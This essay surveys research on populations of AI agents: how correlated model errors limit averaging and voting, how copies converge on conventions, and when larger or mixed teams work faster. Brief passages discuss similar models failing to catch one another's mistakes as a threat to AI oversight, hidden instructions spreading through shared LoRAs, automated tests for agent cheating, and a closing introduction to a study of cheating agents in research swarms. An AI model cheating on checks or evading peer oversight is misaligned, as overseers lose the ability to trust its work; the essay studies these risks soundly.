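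People who make images with AI already download and mix LoRAs, and Millidge says the LoRAs mostly combine as expected. This seems to conflict with the view that separately trained copies can't pool what they learn. Both could be right, since blending a few visual styles is much easier than merging experience from a million jobs.

A LoRA normally works only with the model it was trained for, or a closely related one, so systems that are already similar can share the most. Millidge thinks this limit may be easy to overcome, because he expects large networks to represent the world so similarly that a fairly simple translation could connect them to each other, and even to human brains. He calls his post very speculative.

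Sharing also doesn't have to remove every difference between systems, as long as they keep learning separately. Suppose that in each period every system moves 10% of the way towards the population's average, and separate experience then adds new variation with variance *v*. The total variance *V* settles at about 5.3*v*, the solution of *V* = 0.9²*V* + *v*. If systems move halfway to the average each time, it settles at about 1.3*v*. Millidge himself expects competition to produce many "species" of AI, each adapted to a particular job and to limits on energy and computing power.

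Shared abilities also don't imply shared goals. Two bacteria with the same gene for antibiotic resistance still compete for food, and two firms' agents can use the same LoRA while negotiating against each other. But any flaw or hidden instruction in the LoRA would affect both firms. Sharing could also make bargains easier, because agents with more parts in common may predict one another better.

The case for convergence would be stronger if LoRAs made for one developer's model started to work in another's, and if competing firms routinely exchanged them. It would be weaker if LoRAs interfered with one another as their number grew, or if firms kept their best ones secret. Growing similarity between models wouldn't be enough to show convergence, because models trained on the same data can become alike without exchanging anything.

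## How much the members of an AI population differ

Every benefit claimed for variety among AI systems, from the diversity theorems to Drexler's independent critics, depends on how much those systems really differ.

### What a thousand opinions are worth

A common measure of how much two agents differ is the correlation between their errors, ρ (rho). If both answer the same long list of questions, a ρ of 0 means that one agent's mistakes don't help predict the other's, and a ρ of 1 means that both get exactly the same questions wrong. When the answers are numbers, a high ρ means that the agents' answers tend to be too high or too low together.

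The correlation determines how much a group gains by averaging. If *n* agents make estimates with variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The average of *k* independent estimates has variance σ²/*k*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

1,000 agents are equivalent to about 2 independent ones if ρ = 0.5 (1,000/500.5) and about 10 if ρ = 0.1 (1,000/100.9). The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, so adding another million agents would make almost no difference in either case.

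*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families (series of related models from one developer). The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Across 1,000 pairs of sentences, the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli calculates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

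People also tend to think alike. Kohli estimates that, on three sets of questions, ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent people, while nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent models. But this comparison makes people look more independent than they are, because the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so mistakes that most people make were not counted.

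### Different models

Models from different developers often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random picks would match 33% of the time. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, pairs from a group of 349 models matched 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% for random picks. Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others to anyone.

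The same study had 20 models rate job applicants, then simulated 20 firms that each chose a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. About 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had picked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of the applicants who got no interview may have been unsuitable, because all the firms were filling the same job.

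A more worrying result is that the most accurate models had the most errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance, so raw agreement makes good models look more alike than they are. The corrected measure is

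(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

which is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise. If this continues, models will become less able to catch one another's mistakes just as people find those mistakes harder to spot.

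Newer models still share many errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.53 on mathematics problems and 0.25 on graduate-level science questions. By the formula, any number of such models would be worth at most about two independent ones in mathematics and four in science. Chen's questions differ from those in the 2025 studies, so the figures can't show whether similarity has risen since. Part of any such correlation arises because some questions are hard for everyone. Kohli tried to allow for this by grouping questions by how much people disagreed about them, and found that difficulty explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall.

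Numerical estimates show the same pattern. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when 15 models made rough estimates of unknown quantities, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 when extreme cases count for less. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some of this correlation is unavoidable because unlikely events surprise all forecasters, and the human figures come from different questions.

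Combining models from different families reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Kohli's three most similar pairs were all cross-family, with Claude and Gemini the closest at 0.60. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) had 15 models assess the same claims and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models across families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly.

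The arithmetic explains why. If each model accepts a share *p* of false claims, both accept

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 20%, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. The first term stays at 4% however different the models are. If the more different model is also less accurate, and accepts 25% of false claims, shared errors rise back to 9.5%. A developer who chooses a checker because it differs from the other model can therefore lose most of the benefit if that checker is slightly less accurate.

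There may be better guides to how much models differ than who developed them. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared how 38 models construct their answers. They used a file-compression program, which saves more space on two texts together if the texts share patterns. Pairs of models that differed more by this test chose the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks. The average correlation was a modest −0.22, but the method needs only samples of the models' writing, with no answer key.

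### Questions with no right answer

Where members start matters as well as their errors, because a population searching for new ideas needs different starting points. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, repeating each request 50 times per model, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar pairs of answers were, with 1 meaning identical. Answers from different models had average scores of 0.71 to 0.82. When the request was for a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

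Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these scores lack a fair comparison. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but answers to the same request share a topic and format, which raises their scores. They found that even when such answers expressed different ideas, they typically scored about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two or three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained. Neither study had people answer the same requests, a comparison that would show whether the models are unusually alike.

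Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models. Rivers appeared in 80% of them. The set also included 36 other images, many of which came from answers that listed several metaphors. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. An 80% preference is not far from the 90% in the earlier example, where ten agents choosing among ten approaches covered only about two. The rarer images show that the models can produce alternatives, and Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied answers just by changing the prompt.

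### Copies of one model

Copies of one model are more alike than different models are, as Singer and Garzino Demo expected, but even different models' errors are far from independent. Chen drew repeated answers from the best model in one test and found an error correlation of 0.80 between them, compared with 0.42 between six different models of similar accuracy. At those correlations, any number of copies would be worth at most 1.25 independent opinions, and any number of models like the other six would be worth at most 2.4.

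Random choices among likely next words do little to change this. In the estimation study, once the average answer to a question in a given run was subtracted, the remaining errors in two copies' answers were almost uncorrelated. Averaging many copies therefore removes the random part of the error but not the model's usual mistake on that question, which every copy makes.

Giving copies different instructions can make them differ more, but how much depends on the task. In the estimation study, some runs used different versions of the prompt, and differences between runs accounted for at most 11% of the variation in error. Schaeffer and colleagues' success with open-ended requests suggests that prompts matter more when many answers are acceptable.

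When nothing else favours one answer, experience alone can determine which answer copies of a model prefer. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, had 24 copies of GPT-4o repeatedly exchange names for the same object, choosing from three made-up labels. Each copy remembered its own exchanges. The copies in one run came to prefer a different label from those in another run, despite having the same weights and instructions, because chance had given them different histories of exchanges.

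Experience may not change factual judgments or problem-solving strategies as easily as it changes the use of made-up labels, because training gives a model strong tendencies on questions of law or physics, while there is no evidence for or against a made-up label. None of these experiments gave copies months of different work, separate long-term memories or further training, which are the most likely sources of lasting diversity from experience. The experiments therefore don't show how far apart long-serving agents would grow.

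### Agreement that comes from interaction

Tanaka's experiment is a version of the naming game, which researchers use to study how conventions arise. In another version, described in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), two agents gain points if they choose the same word and lose fewer points if they don't. They get no reward for agreement across the whole population. Tanaka recounts that in 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli found that populations of language models still settle on a single name, even if no agent prefers it at the start. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) notes that minorities of agents can influence the outcome.

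Agents may also conform without any reward or memory. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent one of two meaningless options at random. They then repeatedly picked an agent, showed it everyone else's current choice and asked it to choose again. If *m* is the first option's lead (its share of the group minus the other's), the chance that the agent picks the first option is roughly

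½[tanh(β*m*) + 1].

The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, depends on the model and the size of the group. Suppose 60% of agents hold the first option, so *m* = 0.2. If β is 1, the next agent picks that option about 60% of the time, and the majority stays about the same size. If β is 3, the next agent picks it 77% of the time, and the majority grows. If β is 0.5, the next agent picks it 55% of the time, and the majority shrinks.

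Complete agreement requires β to exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β eventually fell as groups grew, which limited the size of group that could agree completely. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes these limits to perception. Models reliably followed a 75–25 majority in groups of any size, but had trouble detecting a narrow majority in large groups.

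More capable models generally reached agreement in larger groups, and all the models tested are now old, so current ones may have much higher limits on group size. But the agents had no reason to prefer either option and lost nothing by joining the majority, so the experiment doesn't show that they would give up a correct answer to conform. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the results show a basic ingredient of coordination, not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

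Tanaka explains where the winning convention comes from. An agent may be undecided among several names, but it must give its partner one. The partner treats that name as evidence and becomes more likely to use it, so an accidental early choice can spread through the whole group. Tanaka calls this memetic drift, after the genetic drift that makes some gene variants common by luck.

Whether luck decides the outcome depends on the size of the population. When 8 copies of GPT-4o chose between "Dog" and "Cat", the winner varied from run to run. With 800 copies, "Cat" won consistently, because the model had a slight preference for it. In Tanaka's theory, the favoured name wins with probability

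1/(1 + e^(−Γ)), where Γ = *bNh*/α.

Here *N* is the number of agents, *b* is the number of names in each message, *h* is the strength of the preference and α is how far a listener moves towards each message. If *b* = 1, α = 0.5 and *h* = 0.01, an undecided agent gives the favoured name 50.25% of the time. That name then wins 54% of the time among 8 agents, but is practically certain to win among 800. A large population therefore turns a tiny bias that all its members share into a unanimous decision, rather than averaging it out.

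Larger populations take longer to agree. The theory predicts that the total number of exchanges needed grows with the square of the population, so with 100 times as many agents, each takes part in about 100 times as many exchanges. Experiments with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 came close to this. A developer who wanted to preserve variety could therefore stop a large group before it agrees, or divide it into smaller ones. A hundred isolated groups of 8 would probably keep both names in use, whereas a single group of 800 would end up with one. The differences preserved this way would be due to luck. They may be useful starting points for a search, but they are not independent evidence.

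Once a group has converged, its members' votes count as one vote, however different the members were at first. Their shared answer may still be good if they pooled real evidence to reach it. But agreement alone is not a sign that they did, since Tanaka's agents agreed just as completely with no evidence.

### When one success is enough

The effective number applies to averages and, more loosely, to votes. It is a poor guide to search, where a group succeeds if any one member does. Suppose that 1,000 agents each solve 10% of problems, and that the correlation between them is 0.5. The formula makes them worth two independent agents, which would solve 19% of problems between them. The real figure could be much higher or slightly lower:

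- On half the problems, all the agents make the same attempt, and on the other half they try independently. At least one succeeds on about 55% of problems.
- On 82% of problems no agent has any chance, and on the other 18% each has an independent 55% chance. At least one succeeds on only 18% of problems.

Both cases have the same average success and the same ρ. Success in search depends on how often all the agents fail together, and Chen proves that correlations between pairs can't determine this rate for groups of three or more, so it has to be measured directly. Measuring it also tests the Hong–Page theorem's assumption that some member can always help the group make progress.

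On 330 mathematics problems, the best of Chen's 67 models was right 84% of the time. At least one model was right on 95% of the problems. All 67 failed on the remaining 17, more than twice as many as one would expect from the correlations between pairs of models. The models therefore differed enough to be useful in a search, but they shared some weaknesses.

Multiple-choice tests can hide blind spots that all the models share, because at least one of dozens of models is likely to guess the right answer. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model answered correctly. When Chen asked 79 of these questions again without the options, there were 10 that no model answered correctly. The test without options is the better guide for open research problems.

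A search also requires a way to recognise the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that on 98.4% of its questions, at least one of 15 models was right. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, because the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option. If only one agent in a thousand has the right idea, a majority vote will reject it, but a reliable test will identify it. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program against tests. For a disputed point of law, somebody would have to know the answer already or work it out.

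## Whether more agents, and more varied ones, make faster progress

A thousand agents can do a thousand hours of work in an hour, so a large population will often finish sooner than a single agent. It is less obvious how much sooner, or whether the same computing power would have achieved more if one agent had used it to think for longer. It is also unclear whether a laboratory that can afford ten agents would make faster progress with ten copies of its best model or ten different models.

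### More agents on the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, held the budget fixed. In this Google-led study, single agents and small teams had the same tools, the same instructions and about the same number of tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes). The researchers used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some teams had a coordinator that assigned the work, some discussed it as equals and some did both. In the simplest teams, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers together. The average shares of tasks completed were:

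| Tasks | One agent | Best type of team | Worst type of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office work | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can follow the news about a merger while another reads the companies' filings. The best teams therefore did 81% better than a single agent. On planning, which doesn't divide this way, the worst teams did 70% worse than a single agent. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, for example, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. A team had one agent look up the recipe and another check the supplies, although neither job needed a separate agent.

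Teams do so much worse on these tasks because their conversations use tokens from the same budget as their work. A single agent used an average of 4,800 tokens over about 7 turns, or roughly 670 per turn. A team with a coordinator took about 28 turns, which left about 170 tokens per turn. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, the weaker of two Google models did best in teams of seven, and the stronger one gained little from teams of more than five.

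Kim and colleagues also found that teams usually stopped helping once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. If this holds generally, better models will make teams unnecessary for today's tasks, though people will presumably give the teams harder ones. But the finding comes from only six sets of tasks, two of which had 20 tasks each, and from models that are now far behind the best.

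Many other studies overstate what teamwork adds, because they compare a team that makes many attempts with a model that answers once. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reviewed nine studies to compare teams with a lone model that also answers several times and takes a vote. In one of the studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote on five separate answers 74.7%. The vote also cost less than the debate. Across the nine studies, a team beat a single answer in 123 comparisons. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the lone model had several attempts.

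Debate is expensive because the agents have to read one another's messages. Suppose *K* agents debate for *T* rounds, and in each round after the first they all read everyone else's latest answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that the debate uses as many tokens as

*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

separate answers, where *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt (the question makes up the rest). With two rounds and *r* = ½, a debate costs as much as 20 separate answers for 5 agents and 5,150 for 100 agents. Twenty times as many agents therefore cost over 250 times as much. Large populations can avoid this only by limiting who reads what, for example with small groups or short shared notes.

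Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that when all the agents start with the same information and can't consult outside sources, discussion adds no new information. It can still help them make better use of what they have, but so can more attempts or longer thinking. The case for discussion is stronger in long projects, where agents run tests and searches and soon know different facts.

### More agents in the same time

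Someone with a deadline may care more about time than about tokens. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, gave populations of agents six hours to rebuild large programs from scratch. The agents could run the original program, but they couldn't read its code or use the internet. Working without a coordinator, each agent claimed a piece of the program, wrote the code, compared its results with the original's, and merged the code into a shared version. They also posted short notes on what they had learned, including which ideas had failed. All the agents ran on the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

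On the five hardest programs in the benchmark, a single agent's version passed 19.3% of the hidden tests on average, compared with 20.7% for 8 agents, 26.5% for 32 and 28.8% for 128. The researchers tried 1,024 agents on only one of the programs, a document converter called pandoc, where the pass rate rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, describe this growth as logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the population adds about the same number of points. That is only roughly right, since on pandoc each doubling added an average of 2.4 points up to 128 agents and 1.4 points after that. Even if the gain per doubling stayed constant, each doubling would require adding twice as many agents as the one before.

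Larger populations also reached a given score sooner. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the 30-minute check. With 32 agents it took until the 60-minute check, and with 8 it took until the 90-minute check. The single agent was still below 30% after two hours. So 128 agents needed about a third of the time that 8 agents did, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.4 in the growth formula. This rough estimate comes from one program, and it may be too low because the agents started 30 seconds apart, so only about 60 of the 128 were running after half an hour.

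Zhan and colleagues held time equal but not computing power. Allowing for the staggered start, the 1,024 agents worked about 800 times as many hours in total as the single agent. The researchers didn't test whether 1,024 separate attempts, with a good way to pick the best, would have done as well. The single agent was also a weak baseline, since it rarely kept working for six hours until the researchers added a prompt telling it to find more work. Still, a language model writes one token after another, so no single agent could have used that much computing power in six hours. When time is short, running many agents may be the only way to use a lot of computing power.

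Cooperation adds less when agents can divide the work in advance. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. With Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, the agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Anthropic also assigned independent agents to particular parts of the code, and these found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

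The cooperating agents seem to have found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of those flaws were outside the core code to which Anthropic had confined the independent agents. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable. The cooperating agents may therefore have done better because they were free to search where flaws were easy to find, and independent agents could be given the same freedom. But the two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so each found many that the other missed. The cooperating agents also built their own tools and began to specialise, which Anthropic expects to matter more in future.

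Agents find it much harder to work together when each one's work depends on the others'. In a second experiment, Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. All the games were bad. They didn't run at human speed, and players would have struggled to understand the controls. It made little difference whether Anthropic assigned the agents roles, put one of them in charge or let them organise themselves.

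Larger teams also merged a smaller share of their proposed changes into the shared game, especially when they used older models. Eighty copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes and left most of them unfinished, often because the changes conflicted. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided the problem by almost never working on the same files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its changes. Newer models are therefore coordinating better, but not all in the same way.

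The agents that rebuilt pandoc also depended on one another's code, yet they kept making progress, probably in part because they could compare their version with the original at any time and see what was wrong. Nobody had given the game builders a way to measure whether a game was fun.

Sometimes extra agents have nothing useful to do. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) reports no significant difference in quality between groups of 64 and 256 agents. The smaller group scored 0.96, apparently out of 1, and about 45% of the agents in the larger group chose to sit out. In *AgentFugue* (2026), up to eight copies of a model answered hard web-search questions and shared what they found. Each copy needed fewer searches as the team grew, but its accuracy stopped improving at about five copies.

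Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, which they call the efficient size. Tokens per agent is a doubtful measure of efficiency, since the total cost rose with every increase in team size and their scaling test didn't measure whether larger teams built better applications.

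### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run

The most striking result from a large population of agents came in September 2026, when OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether the speed of a smooth flow could grow without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest and is then pushed by a smooth force. In their solution, a whirl of fluid spirals inwards and stretches into a thin strand, moving faster as it shrinks.

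OpenAI began the run because its researchers heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, the set that includes Navier–Stokes. They had been training a new model since 28 August, and it was doing unusually well at mathematics. According to OpenAI, they set it to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

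The first breakthrough came from nearly 100 agents, far fewer than 10,000. They spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity (its internal friction), and proved that a smooth flow can break down under these equations too. OpenAI then gave the Euler solution to the agents it moved onto Navier–Stokes. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compares the staff, who passed ideas between the groups of agents, to a bumble bee carrying pollen.

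The agents produced the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first of them started. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean and checking it. The agents had written about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and sent 2.7 million messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens, so most of their effort went into their own work rather than into messages.

OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The blogger Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote on all the problems would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes share of that would be about $6.5 million.

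The rumour was about two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. Willison writes that they had worked on the problem for almost a year with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had made a breakthrough on 15 August. They had solved a version of the Euler problem with an outside force, while OpenAI's agents solved the version without one.

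Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied the rumours about where the proof came from and said the company's model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means. But the magazine adds that OpenAI's proof for Navier–Stokes followed a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI maintains that the proofs differ significantly.

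Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts, and says he got no answer. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. The company can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but it considers this unlikely.

The two sides also disagree about what happened next. OpenAI says it offered a joint announcement recognising the pair's priority. According to Buckmaster's statement, which Scientific American also describes, OpenAI offered him sole authorship of a paper on the Navier–Stokes result but wanted to exclude Alpöge, who works for a competitor. OpenAI has since recognised the pair's priority on the version of the Euler problem they solved, and says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

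The dispute affects how much we can say the agents achieved by themselves. Even if the agents never saw the pair's work, OpenAI learned from the rumour that AI could probably solve a problem of this kind, and that it had a rival to beat. Knowing that an answer is within reach makes it much easier to justify spending millions of dollars on a search.

The run shows that a large population of agents can solve a famous problem in days, but not how much its size mattered. OpenAI's account includes no run with a single agent or a smaller group at equal computing power. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, a single agent would need about 100 years to do as much work at the same pace. More practical comparisons would be 1,000 agents working for about five weeks, or 10,000 agents that couldn't exchange ideas.

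Without such comparisons, the new model could explain much of the success. The Euler result took about 5,000 hours of agents' work, less than 1% of what 10,000 agents could do in 88 hours. OpenAI also upgraded the model again during the run. It published data in which the share of open mathematical problems solved rises with the logarithm of the computing power used but, as Crawley and Tanaka point out, doesn't say whether the extra computing power went to more agents, longer thinking or both.

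### Whether mixed teams do better

Almost all the groups described so far consisted of copies of one model, which limits how much adding more agents can help. When Anthropic asked a group of its agents to each create something impressive, over half built either compilers or programs that draw images by tracing rays of light, even though they could talk to one another. They also ran into similar failures. Different models might try more varied projects, although their errors are correlated too.

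Experiments on mixed teams have produced opposite results. According to *When Agents Disagree* (2026), Wang and colleagues found in 2024 that combining answers from different models gave better results than any single model. In 2025, Li and colleagues found that combining several answers from one model worked better than combining answers from different models, on every benchmark they tried. *When Agents Disagree* attributes much of the difference to how a team reaches its final answer, particularly whether a judge picks one answer or a model blends them all.

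Suppose a strong model is right 70% of the time and a weaker one 50% of the time, and their errors are independent. A perfect judge, who picks the right answer whenever either model gives it, would be right 85% of the time. A judge that chose at random would be right only 60% of the time, which is worse than using the strong model alone. Two copies of the strong model carry less risk, because even a random choice between them is right 70% of the time. But if the copies often make the same mistakes, a perfect judge might gain only a few points. A mixed team is therefore worth more when the answers are easy to check.

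Some comparisons clearly favour mixed teams. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), mixed-model teams of four or more agents did better on logic problems than teams using only the best single model. The advantage reached 14 percentage points with eight agents. Adding copies of one model often produced shrinking or unstable gains.

Models can also complement one another by doing different jobs. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) paired a planner, which broke a task into steps, with an executor, which carried them out. It tested every pairing of four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five benchmarks.

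To allow for cost, the study compared each mixed team with a blend of the two single-model teams. If one single-model team scores 40% for $1 per task and the other scores 60% for $3, using each for half the tasks gives an average of 50% for $2. A mixed team that costs $2 per task must therefore score above 50% to improve on the blend. On a software benchmark, a team with GPT-5.4 as planner and the cheaper MiniMax-M2.7 as executor scored 44 points above its blend. With the roles swapped, the team scored 8 points below. A team with Claude Opus 4.6 as planner and GLM-5.1 as executor scored 36 points below its blend. On financial questions, where the four models were about equally good, mixing them made almost no difference.

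The largest gains and losses are probably exaggerated, because they are the extremes of 60 mixed pairings and some of that spread must be luck. The explanation is plausible, though. Executors cost about six times as much as planners in a typical task, so a cheap model that is good at execution can save a lot of money. But a company has to find out which model suits which role, and Jiang and colleagues found that this varied with the kind of task.

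Mixed teams don't necessarily benefit from debate. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 230 teams of three small models. The models either debated for three rounds or gave nine separate answers between them and took a vote, which used about as much compute. Voting did better on three of four benchmarks and about equally well on the fourth. It also beat the best single small model by a wide margin, although some of that gain may have come from having nine attempts.

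Mixing models can also make cooperation harder. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) compared six mixed teams with single-model teams made from the same models. The mixed teams scored 3.3 points lower on coordination, perhaps because different models communicate and plan in different ways. But they usually did better on the basic tasks, and five of the six scored within a point of the single-model average overall.

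In the Google-led study, Kim and colleagues also tested 13 mixed teams on web research. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model, while those without one scored 2 points higher, mostly because of the stronger model in the team. A laboratory with one model far ahead of the rest may therefore get more from using copies of it. The case for variety is stronger when several models are about equally good overall but have different strengths.

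### What limits extra agents in AI research

Faster problem-solving leads to faster AI progress only if agents can speed up AI research. Many ideas in that field need to be tested, so an agent often has to wait for a result before it knows what to try next. If each agent takes an hour to prepare a test and the laboratory's machines can run 200 tests an hour, 200 agents are enough to keep the machines busy. Increasing the number to 1,000 would lengthen the queue without producing more results.

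In *CompoundingKernel*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Amazon encountered this limit when they used over 1,000 agents at once to write kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's basic operations on a graphics processor (GPU). Faster kernels let a laboratory do the same AI work with less GPU time. On 209 problems from a public benchmark, the agents' kernels ran on average 4.4 times as fast as the standard versions.

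Early in the run, about five requests were waiting for every GPU, yet the GPUs were busy only 13% of the time because each agent reserved one while an ordinary processor prepared its code. The team fixed this and several other problems together, and the number of kernels tested per hour rose 3.6-fold with the same number of GPUs and agent slots. They conclude that the supply of reliable measurements limited progress more than the number of agents did. That seems likely, but they didn't test it directly by changing the number of agents.

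Another experiment by Qu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They compared two methods of deciding what the agents should try next, one run by a language model and the other by a fixed formula. Given equal time, the language model's method produced faster kernels on 35 of 38 problems. It did so by making 2.4 times as many correct attempts in that time, not by choosing better ideas. When both methods had the same number of attempts, it won on only 15 problems.

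Extra attempts also became less valuable as the search went on. The first 2% of the kernels the agents tested produced 81% of the total improvement. A population 50 times smaller might therefore have achieved most of the gain in the same time, though the last part of the gain decided many places in the benchmark's rankings.

Computing power limits agents because they need it both to think and to run experiments. If a laboratory already uses half its chips to run 1,000 agents and half for their experiments, adding another 1,000 agents would leave no chips for experiments. Testing a kernel takes one GPU for a short time, but testing a new way to train a model may require training one. When experiments need that much computing power, a few agents that choose their experiments well could be more useful than thousands that try everything.

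Human review can be slower still. Amazon's kernels were typically about 7,000 lines long, and the agents wrote them faster than people could have checked them. The team relied on automatic tests for correctness and cheating, but a person still had to approve each kernel before publication. Anthropic's unplayable games illustrate that tests can't replace people's judgement everywhere.

The Navier–Stokes run shows how much the speed of checking can matter. The search took 88 hours and the Lean proof another 17, or 105 hours in all. Making the search ten times faster, with no change to the checking, would have cut the total to about 26 hours, a quarter of the original time. If people had needed two weeks to check the proof by hand, the same faster search would have shortened the project by only about a fifth.

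These experiments suggest that extra agents will speed up some parts of AI research much more than others, though none measured how quickly a laboratory's AI improves as a whole. Extra agents should help most with work such as writing faster kernels, where a computer can easily test each attempt. It is much harder to test whether a new system will behave well in situations nobody has tried, so adding agents could improve AI's capabilities faster than people's ability to judge whether it is safe.

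## Whether agents correct one another or spread one another's faults

The safety case for a population of AI agents depends on its members noticing one another's faults and being able to act on them. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by accident while trying to study how agents collaborate, and published the results in September 2026 as *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*.

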